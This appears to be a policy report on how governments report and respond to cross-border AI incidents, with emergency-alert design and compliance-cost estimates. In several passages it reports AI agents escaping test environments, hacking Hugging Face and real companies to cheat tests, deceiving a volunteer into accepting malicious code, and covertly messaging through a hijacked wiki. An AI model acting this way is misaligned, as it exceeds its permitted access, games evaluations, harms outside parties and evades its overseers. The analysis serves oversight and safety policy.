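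One dramatic event can also appear several times. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (21 July), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (28 July), and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (23 August). The last entry followed news of an investigation, not a new attack. Meanwhile, a job applicant who is wrongly rejected and never learns that software made the decision will not appear in any database.

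The databases are useful for finding examples and spotting new kinds of failure, but a regulator should not use them to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. That would require mandatory reports under a stable definition of an incident, and a measure of how much people use the systems. As of May 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. China's duty to report illegal content is a partial exception.

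### Would developers have had to report the events of July 2026?

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find answers to the test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, as The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* describes. On 4 August UK AISI published its account of the cyber tests discussed earlier.

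AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and informed GitHub, the platform where most of the activity took place.

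None of the developers' incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute exempts deception only during a test designed to bring it out, and these were tests of hacking. However, the clause applies only if a model deceives its own developer, and in AISI's worst case the agent deceived a volunteer. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

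California might still learn of such behaviour later from large developers' summaries of risks from internal use, though these need not describe any particular incident. Developers must submit the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The position in the EU is less clear. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and ties Article 55 to market access. On this reading, an unreleased model could break into a European company without the Act requiring a report. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawyers could dispute whether that phrase includes a test that reached the real world by accident. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun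 releasing to partners in June.

OpenAI has since filed an EU report about a related case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The filing suggests that OpenAI thinks the duty may cover such events, or would rather not test whether it does. It also shows the weakness of "without undue delay", because outsiders cannot tell whether the report was late.

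In Britain, no binding AI law required anyone to report. The public learned of the tests because AISI and the developers chose to publish, but voluntary disclosure has limits. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew and when. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, and it has asked California for a stricter law. A sensible rule would cover any unauthorised action by an AI agent against an outside computer system or person, even if the action failed or happened during a test.

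### An intrusion at a German hospital

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent run by a Californian developer breaks into a hospital network in Germany and copies patient records. The developer sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's code. The hospital notices an intruder but does not know it is an AI agent. The developer finds out six days later, when it reviews its logs.

The hospital's duties come from older laws. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. EU data-protection law separately allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

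| Day | Event or deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital notices the intruder | Nobody yet |
| 1 | Hospital's early warning | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security |
| 3 | Hospital's fuller notification and data-breach report | The same office; the responsible data-protection authority |
| 6 | The developer traces the intrusion to its agent | Nobody yet |
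| 9 | Developer's report to New York, only if a patient was hurt | Department of Financial Services |
| 11 | Developer's report under the EU's code | The EU's AI Office |
| 21 | Developer's report to California, only if a patient was hurt | Office of Emergency Services |
| About 33 | Hospital's final report | Federal Office for Information Security |

If the intrusion disabled equipment and injured a patient, California would probably count it as harm from loss of control. Its Office of Emergency Services would then be the last authority to learn of the intrusion, three weeks after the hospital noticed it and ten days after the AI Office. Illinois would probably be due a report as well. If nobody was hurt, no US state would have a right to a report. The developer's staff and computers are likely to be in California, so the government best placed to inspect them might never learn of the case.

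The German authorities know about the intrusion from the first day but may treat it as an ordinary crime until the developer or the AI Office tells them about the agent. In those ten days the same agent could enter other hospitals. Article 55 requires the developer to inform national authorities only "as appropriate", and the code's five-day reporting period does not start until the developer suspects its model was involved.

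The delay in this example is realistic. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED. In Anthropic's three cases, the victims had noticed nothing. Reports therefore need to come from both developers and victims. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The California Legislature's text already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a foreign hospital might be able to use that channel.

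### Too many reports, liability and secrecy

Officials worry that a broad definition of an incident would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. The Future Society's participants favoured mandatory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses. The number of reports is a weak objection to making frontier developers report near misses, because the rules cover only a handful of companies and one official spending half an hour on each report could screen about 3,000 short reports a year. The objection is much stronger if every business that uses AI has to report, so a voluntary channel makes more sense for those businesses.

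Developers may also avoid reporting incidents because a report could become evidence against them. Under the European Commission's template, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. India's planned national database would go further and separate reporting from penalties altogether. Aviation has long kept safety investigations separate from questions of blame, partly so that crews will describe their own mistakes.

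Complete immunity would be a mistake for AI, because a developer could escape punishment for negligence by reporting it. A law could instead stop courts from using the report as evidence, while leaving victims free to prove their case from other records. Penalties for failing to report should remain, because leniency will not persuade a company that would rather say nothing. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers both see the problems first and decide whether to escalate them.

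Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sending reports abroad. A report may describe an unrepaired software flaw or a way around a model's safeguards, or contain a patient's records. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. The EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that keeps it confidential.

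Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by splitting each report in two. A short notice would name the model by its registry identifier and give the type of incident, the countries affected, whether the danger continues and whom to call. It would contain no technical secrets. The authority that received it would send it the same day to every affected country and to the developer's home jurisdiction. The full report would stay with the first authority, which could share it under a confidentiality agreement. In the hospital case, Germany and California would learn about the agent by day 11, even if no patient was hurt.

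## Responding to an AI emergency that crosses borders

Ordinary incident reports can wait, but in an emergency somebody must decide within hours whether to restrict a model. The people at risk may live in a different country from the company that can switch it off, and no treaty settles who makes the decision. So far there are national plans, researchers' proposals, and a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for incident alerts.

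### Eight steps and who would take them

The table covers an emergency from the first sign to the final review. Most of the powers it lists come from laws that governments wrote for other purposes.

| Step | Who decides | Power | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, victims and national cyber agencies | Reporting laws; in the EU, independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert | A contact line staffed day and night |
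| Grading | A duty officer at the national AI or cyber authority | None, unless a grade triggers legal duties | Written alert levels with examples |
| Declaration | A head of government or minister; in the United States, the president or a governor | General emergency laws | Legal advice on whether those laws cover a software failure |
| Notice to other states | A national contact point | Cybersecurity law within the EU; elsewhere, voluntary agreements | Contact lists and a short form |
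| Containment | The developer or a cloud company; a government if they refuse | Terms of service; the EU's power to restrict or recall a model; US export controls on foreign access | Rehearsed shutdowns; backups for essential users |
| Public communication | The authority leading the response | Ordinary powers to inform the public | Draft messages, including one that cancels a false alarm |
| Recovery | The authority that imposed the restrictions | The same law as the restrictions | Conditions for restoring service |
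| Review | An independent investigator | Usually a new statute | Preserved logs; protection for witnesses |

Grading is the least developed step. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research institute RAND, examined cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Detection also depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, so a duty officer grading an incident may have to rely on the account of the company whose model caused it.

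The RAND team wants governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write procedures for escalating warnings and practise them regularly, and governments would consider making reports mandatory. The team also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Officials may therefore need to act before they are certain.

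Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three severity classes. In the lowest, operators isolate the affected systems. In the second, governments shut down parts of a network or cut off computing power. In the highest, they might shut down electricity supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Within each class, the response depends on the cause. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trigger automatically and are easy to reset, and thinks governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. US stock exchanges already use circuit-breakers to halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. If a system is deliberately working against its operators, officials would escalate step by step, with authorisation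 at the national security level.

Officials may not know the cause in the first hours, however, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework. They should therefore begin with measures that suit either cause and are easy to reverse, such as suspending one function of a model. For coordination between governments, a simple scale based on who can still stop the harm would be enough:

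| Level | When it applies | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The incident could have spread abroad, but the developer has stopped it | A short notice to other contact points within a day |
| 2 | Harm has reached a second country, or the developer cannot confirm that it has stopped the incident | Calls to affected states within two hours; the developer suspends the function involved for up to 24 hours |
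| 3 | Essential services are failing in several countries, or nobody can stop the system | Ministers take over and decide whether to use emergency powers |

A duty officer could declare the first two levels without waiting for a minister. A minister would have to declare the third because its measures can themselves do great harm. Every rating should be provisional. Japan, for example, first rated the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident at 4 on the seven-level international scale and raised it to 7 a month later.

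Exercises could show whether officials can make these decisions in time. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through simulated cyber incidents involving AI. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. The playbook gives nobody the power to restrict a model. A more useful exercise would include foreign officials and make participants decide whether to shut down a model.

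### China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. China's general emergency law already provides a chain of command, in which the central government leads on the worst disasters and local governments handle smaller ones.

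The more detailed instrument is a guide for companies that offer generative AI, which a national standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also divides the response into the four phases of the emergency law. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase:

| Phase | What the guide asks of companies | Measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest |
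|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before an emergency | Protections tied to levels of dangerous capability; direct channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; checks by cloud companies for AI running out of control |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Suspending or restricting access to the model; reports to authorities or the public |
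| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Investigations that do not assign blame; exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

Zhang and colleagues mainly recommend that China require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep a "frontier safety policy", a safety framework that ties specific protections to levels of dangerous capability. Companies have not reliably done this voluntarily. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories named in the study. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

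The proposal would help less once an emergency is under way. Zhang and colleagues compare the measures that interest them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. None of the measures in their table involves warning a foreign government.

China's regulators had a small test in early 2026, when many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. They could do this because they have authority over those users, but the order would not have bound anyone running the software abroad.

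### The US–China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed a channel through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's official news agency confirmed only that the two men had discussed AI, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

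President Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that both governments then announced a "bilateral communication channel", which the White House said was for "SI incidents" and China's State Council said was for "AI incidents". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two countries also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

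In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks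 in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) did not mention the incident channel. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The agreement to have a channel is therefore firm, but its design is largely unknown. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer to three basic questions:

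- what kind of incident requires an alert
- who will staff the channel
- what each government should do after an alert

The governments have not published a response time either, which is a serious omission given past experience. The military hotline between the United States and China, in use since 2008, allows 48 hours for a response, and US officials have complained that sometimes nobody answers. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary.

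Choosing the staff is also difficult. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel ended with the change of US administration. Permanent staff at CNCERT and CISA would be a better choice for the first call, because they already handle cyber incidents and usually stay when governments change. They could acknowledge an alert within an hour and leave explanations until later.

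Bessent's phrase about each country's own models also leaves unclear whether China should send the alert if a group in a third country misuses a Chinese model that anyone can download. China might not know about the misuse. The channel gives other countries, such as Germany and Brazil, no right to a warning.

### Early warning after Chernobyl and in epidemics

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

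The World Health Organization (WHO) works under broader rules, the International Health Regulations. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China took about three months to report the first outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An event that meets at least two of four criteria: serious impact, unusual nature, risk of international spread, risk of travel or trade restrictions |
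| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Use of unofficial reports | Not covered | WHO may use them and ask the state to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours |
| Who can declare an international emergency | Nobody | WHO's director-general, after advice from a committee of experts |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

The health regulations are the better template for AI because WHO does not have to wait for the affected government to admit a problem, and its director-general can declare an emergency over that government's objection. An AI body would need both powers even more. Sweden could detect the fallout from Chernobyl without Moscow's help, but foreign investigators may find no sign of which model was responsible for an attack by an AI agent.

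The four criteria could also be adapted for AI, perhaps to ask whether the harm is serious, whether it could spread to another country, whether the developer has failed to stop it, and whether other people can run the same model. Two positive answers would require notice. Officials could answer these questions before they knew the cause.

The health deadlines are too slow to copy for AI emergencies. A state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO, so it can take three days and still comply. Having a single alert level also causes problems. In January 2020, WHO's committee on the new coronavirus was divided over declaring an emergency and suggested considering an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency a week later. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but not an intermediate one. The United States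 rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

The nuclear system is better rehearsed. Each member of the convention must keep a contact point available at all times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs regular exercises to test the arrangements. In June 2025, more than 70 countries took part in a 36-hour exercise that simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear power plant.

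### How fear of economic loss delays notice

A legal duty to notify often fails when a government has more to lose by giving notice than by staying silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and researchers traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak. Russia, a party to the nuclear convention, denied that Mayak was the source, and no government ever reported an accident.

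International bodies can hesitate for similar reasons. Guinea confirmed an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. The Associated Press obtained internal documents showing that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies.

In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, as the rules intend. Within about two days, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa, although WHO advised against blanket bans. Other governments could see that they too might face restrictions if they reported an outbreak early.

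AI developers face the same incentive not to report problems. Since the US licence requirement of June 2026, a developer that finds a weakness in a model's safeguards has had reason to fear losing its whole foreign market if it reports the weakness.

The incentive can be put in numbers. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a country $2 billion in lost business, and getting caught hiding it would cost $5 billion. If *q* is the chance of discovery, reporting is the cheaper choice only if

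5 × *q* > 2, so *q* > 40%.

If other governments promised to restrict only the affected function, for a limited time, the cost of reporting might fall to $500 million. Reporting would then be cheaper than not reporting whenever the chance of discovery, *q*, exceeded 10 percent. Governments can also raise *q* by accepting reports from victims, researchers and whistleblowers, as WHO does with unofficial reports, and the best agreement would include both measures.

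### One emergency with a hosted model and with a downloadable one

Suppose that in March 2027, AI agents start breaking into the computers of water companies in Germany and Brazil. In one version of this scenario, the agents use a model that runs only on a Californian developer's servers. In the other, an unknown group runs the agents on rented computers, using a Chinese model that anyone can download. In both cases, governments already have a shared registry index and the three alert levels set out above.

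| Hour | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Water companies detect intruders and switch to manual control | The same |
| 4 | German and Brazilian cyber agencies compare evidence, suspect AI agents and declare level 2 | The same |
| 6 | The evidence leads to the developer, whose emergency contact is in the registry; its logs show 14 accounts running the agents | The evidence leads to cloud companies in four countries; none of them can see all the agents |
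| 8 | The developer suspends the accounts; the US contact point warns other states | Two cloud companies shut down the computers, one asks for a court order, and one does not answer |
| 12 | The attackers open new accounts; the developer suspends agent functions worldwide, except for listed essential users | Investigators find the model on a seized computer, match its fingerprint to the registry and call the Chinese contact point |
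| 24 | The attacks have stopped | A hosting site removes the model, but thousands of people have copies; water supplies fail in a third country, and ministers declare level 3 |
| 36 | The automatic suspension expires; the developer agrees to extend it while outsiders test its new account checks | The third cloud company complies with a court order; water companies in 20 countries receive advice on blocking the attack |
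| 48 | Service returns in stages, and authorities lower the alert to level 1 | Attacks continue from the fourth country at a lower rate; level 3 stays in force |

The first version ends quickly because one company controls every copy of the model and cooperates. If the company refused, the European Commission could order it to restrict the model in the EU, and the US government could again cut off foreigners through export controls. But neither power clearly covers American customers, and the attackers might hold American accounts. A federal emergency law should close this gap by allowing a short suspension for all users.

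Switching off a widely used model can also cause a second emergency. A hospital that relies on the model to sort urgent cases could be in trouble within minutes. Developers should therefore keep a list of essential users who are exempt from the shutdown, and those users should practise working without the model. The exemption must be narrow, since attackers would try to get onto the list.

In the second version, officials can't contain the model, so they must limit the computers it runs on and protect its targets. They need contacts at cloud companies, orders that foreign courts will recognise quickly, and a way to reach thousands of small water companies. The Chinese government could have the developer explain how the model behaves and help defenders recognise it, but could not recall the copies. If someone stole the hosted model's weights, the first version would become the second.

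The Chinese contact point would also matter because German or American officials who discovered a Chinese model inside water systems might suspect the Chinese state. A quick call offering help and technical records could not prove the state's innocence, but it would give investigators something to check.

### False alarms, misuse of powers and distrust

An authority that never raised a false alarm would almost certainly act too late. Suppose suspending a model for one day costs its users $50 million, while the emergency it would prevent costs $10 billion. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency exceeds 0.5 percent (50 million ÷ 10 billion). But if an official acted every time the chance was exactly 0.5 percent, 199 out of 200 suspensions would be false alarms, and developers would soon stop cooperating.

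Starting with a short measure reduces the problem. At the same rate, a one-hour pause would cost about $2 million. If an hour were enough to check the evidence, officials would need to impose the full suspension only in cases that still looked dangerous.

Authorities also need to prepare a way to cancel an alarm. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. The agency had not prepared a message for a false alarm. An AI authority should publish what it knows, what it does not know and when it will next report. It should also correct mistakes through the same channels as the original warning.

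Emergency powers are open to abuse because the public often cannot see the evidence for using them. Governments already cut off communications for political reasons. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government with the power to suspend AI models could use it to silence critics before an election or to favour a domestic company over a foreign competitor.

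Time limits are the most important safeguard. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. In the United States, presidents have renewed one national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An AI emergency law should set time limits like Britain's and require a published reason for each order. A court should be able to review the evidence in private if publishing it would help attackers.

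Distrust between rivals is harder to fix with legislation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina has the same worry and suggests joint exercises or parallel ones, in which each country works through the same scenario with its own staff. Parallel exercises do not require either side to show the other its defences.

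A country might also exploit the channel, for example by sending a false alert to see how the other responds, so each alert should include evidence the recipient can check, such as the times and internet addresses of an attack. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher also cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Both governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of responsibility.

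Even an accurate warning is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance. The notice did not reach Russia's radar operators, who feared an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow used to exchange test messages every hour. The United States and China could test their AI channel daily and occasionally require the person who answers to pass the message to the officials who would have to act on it.

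## Counting costs and benefits

Governments comparing the instruments need to know who bears each cost and whether it recurs. Testing an emergency hotline every day costs a government a few salaries, while holding back a frontier model for a month can cost its developer more than years of paperwork. Governments also need to separate the cost of complying with a rule from the extra cost of complying with different rules in different jurisdictions, because coordination can save only the extra cost.

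### What to count

| Who pays | One-off costs | Recurring costs | What coordination could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Quality system; reporting procedures | Staff, tests and fees; profit lost to delay | Repeated filings and tests; reviews held one after another |
| Government | Secure database; testing facilities; recruitment | Expert staff, inspections and exercises | Duplicate portals and tests |
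| Businesses and public bodies that use AI | New software; staff training | Supervision of the system; higher prices; late products | Losses when developers withhold products from small markets |

Suppose a developer must register a model in four jurisdictions. The first filing takes 200 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $30,000. The other three registries measure compute differently and require different documents, so each filing takes another 120 hours. The total is 560 hours, or $84,000. With a common form, each extra filing might take 10 hours, and the total would fall to $34,500. Coordination would save $49,500 but would not reduce the $30,000 cost of the first filing.

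Delay can cost far more. If the model would earn $3 million a day in profit, three 30-day safety reviews held one after another would postpone $270 million. Three simultaneous reviews would postpone only $90 million, the same as one review that all three governments accept. Governments can therefore cut the delay from 90 days to 30 by starting their reviews together, even if they are far from ready to recognise each other's results. Some of the postponed profit would come later, but rivals might take the rest.

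Organisations that use AI have costs too. According to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 833*, a bill on human oversight of AI, the state's Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. The state fire department already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate the cost.

### The disputed cost of the EU's AI Act

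The best-known cost estimates concern the EU's AI Act and were made before the law took its final form. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that compliance would add as much as 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system.

Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, used the study to predict a much larger burden, including a fall of almost 20 percent in AI investment. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the study's 17 percent figure to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The true figure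 would be lower still, because the 17 percent applies only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the 10 percent assumption.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality-management system. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller included this cost and estimated up to €400,000 for a small firm. Commission staff left it out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

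Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would reduce an average small or medium-sized firm's profits by 40 percent, or €400,000 of an assumed €1 million a year. But most of that cost falls in the first year. Over five years, the upper estimate averages about €137,000 a year, or 14 percent of profits, which is still a heavy burden for a small firm with one AI product.

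The newer evidence is limited. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeated the 2021 estimate of at most about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. It also acknowledged that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. In a small survey of companies that had promised to comply early, a fifth of the 44 respondents expected their costs to be at least 80 percent higher without official standards.

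American estimates are no more certain. Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, warned that compliance cost estimates are notoriously unreliable and tried using language models to produce them. AEI (2025) later used four models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Such figures are educated guesses, and agreement between the models would add little confidence because they were trained on much of the same text.

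All these estimates concern rules for applications. The official analyses of SB 53, which covers frontier developers, estimate the state's costs but not the developers'. Even a good estimate of compliance costs would omit some effects. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* lists higher prices for consumers, extra harm to small firms and changes in public trust. Some omissions could make a rule look more expensive than it is, since greater trust could increase sales.

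### What governments spend

California plans to spend little on SB 53. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) sets out the governor's proposal for the first full budget year:

- **Office of Emergency Services:** two posts and $618,000 a year to receive incident reports and risk summaries
- **Department of Justice:** eight posts, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that

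The Department of Justice's figure seems to be a rough guess. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the department had already asked for eight staff at $2 million a year in August 2025, when the bill still required outside audits and incident reports to the department. Legislators then dropped the audits and redirected the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the department's request hardly changed.

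Checking companies costs more than collecting their reports. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot initiative for a state commission that would register frontier companies, certify them every year, conduct audits and issue emergency orders. The office expected costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. The estimate is broad because the office did not know how many companies the commission would regulate or how it would use its powers.

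Expert staff are a large part of the expense. An analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 69* estimated that an AI programme at the Department of Justice would cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, more than three times what the department requested for SB 53. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to give the AI Office more supervisory work estimated that this would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. At the €70,000 salary that officials assumed for cybersecurity staff, paying all 53 would cost €3.7 million a year, though AI specialists would probably cost more.

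Public testing institutes have very different budgets. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart in 2024. Neither figure gives the cost of testing one model, because the institutes also do research. A country that wants to repeat developers' tests should still expect to spend much more than California plans to spend on receiving reports.

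Governments can pass these costs on to developers. New York will charge large frontier developers a share of its oversight costs, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes similar fees in Illinois. If ten developers shared a bill of $20 million equally, each would pay $2 million. That is small for a company with $500 million in revenue but would be a serious obstacle for a start-up.

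### Fees in older industries

Approval can cost far more than registration. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US Food and Drug Administration charged medical device companies an annual fee of $9,280 to register a site. The standard fee for an application to approve a high-risk device was $540,783, about 58 times as much. Neither fee covers the manufacturer's own tests and clinical trials.

In 2015, the EU set the standard fee for registering a high-volume chemical substance at €33,699. Companies that registered one jointly paid €25,274 each, a quarter less. They could also share safety data, which can cost far more to produce than the fee. AI developers could not share tests in the same way because each model is different, but several governments could share the results of tests on one model.

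The European Union's *Progress on simplification* (2025) predicts that simpler medical-device rules would save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. The estimate covers the whole industry and does not show the cost of a single certificate, but it suggests that paperwork can become a major expense when rules apply to thousands of manufacturers. Frontier AI rules apply to only a handful of developers.

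### What coordination can save

The clearest estimate comes from a proposed EU portal for reporting cyber incidents and data breaches. Companies would report once, and the portal would pass the report to every authority entitled to it. Commission staff compared one EU portal with separate national ones:

| | One EU portal | 27 national portals |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | €6 million | €15 million |
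| Staff to run it | 8 | 54 to 108 |

For companies, the staff assumed that a report takes 12 hours and costs about €440, and that a single portal would halve the cost. Based on the 1,340 reports that one EU database received in 2024, companies would save about €295,000 a year. The staff calculated that the saving would be €41.5 million if companies reported every incident. But that figure relies on a survey by Cloudflare, which sells protection against cyberattacks, and on the assumption that the law requires a report for every incident. The saving on construction is more credible, since European financial supervisors had arrived at similar costs for their own central portal.

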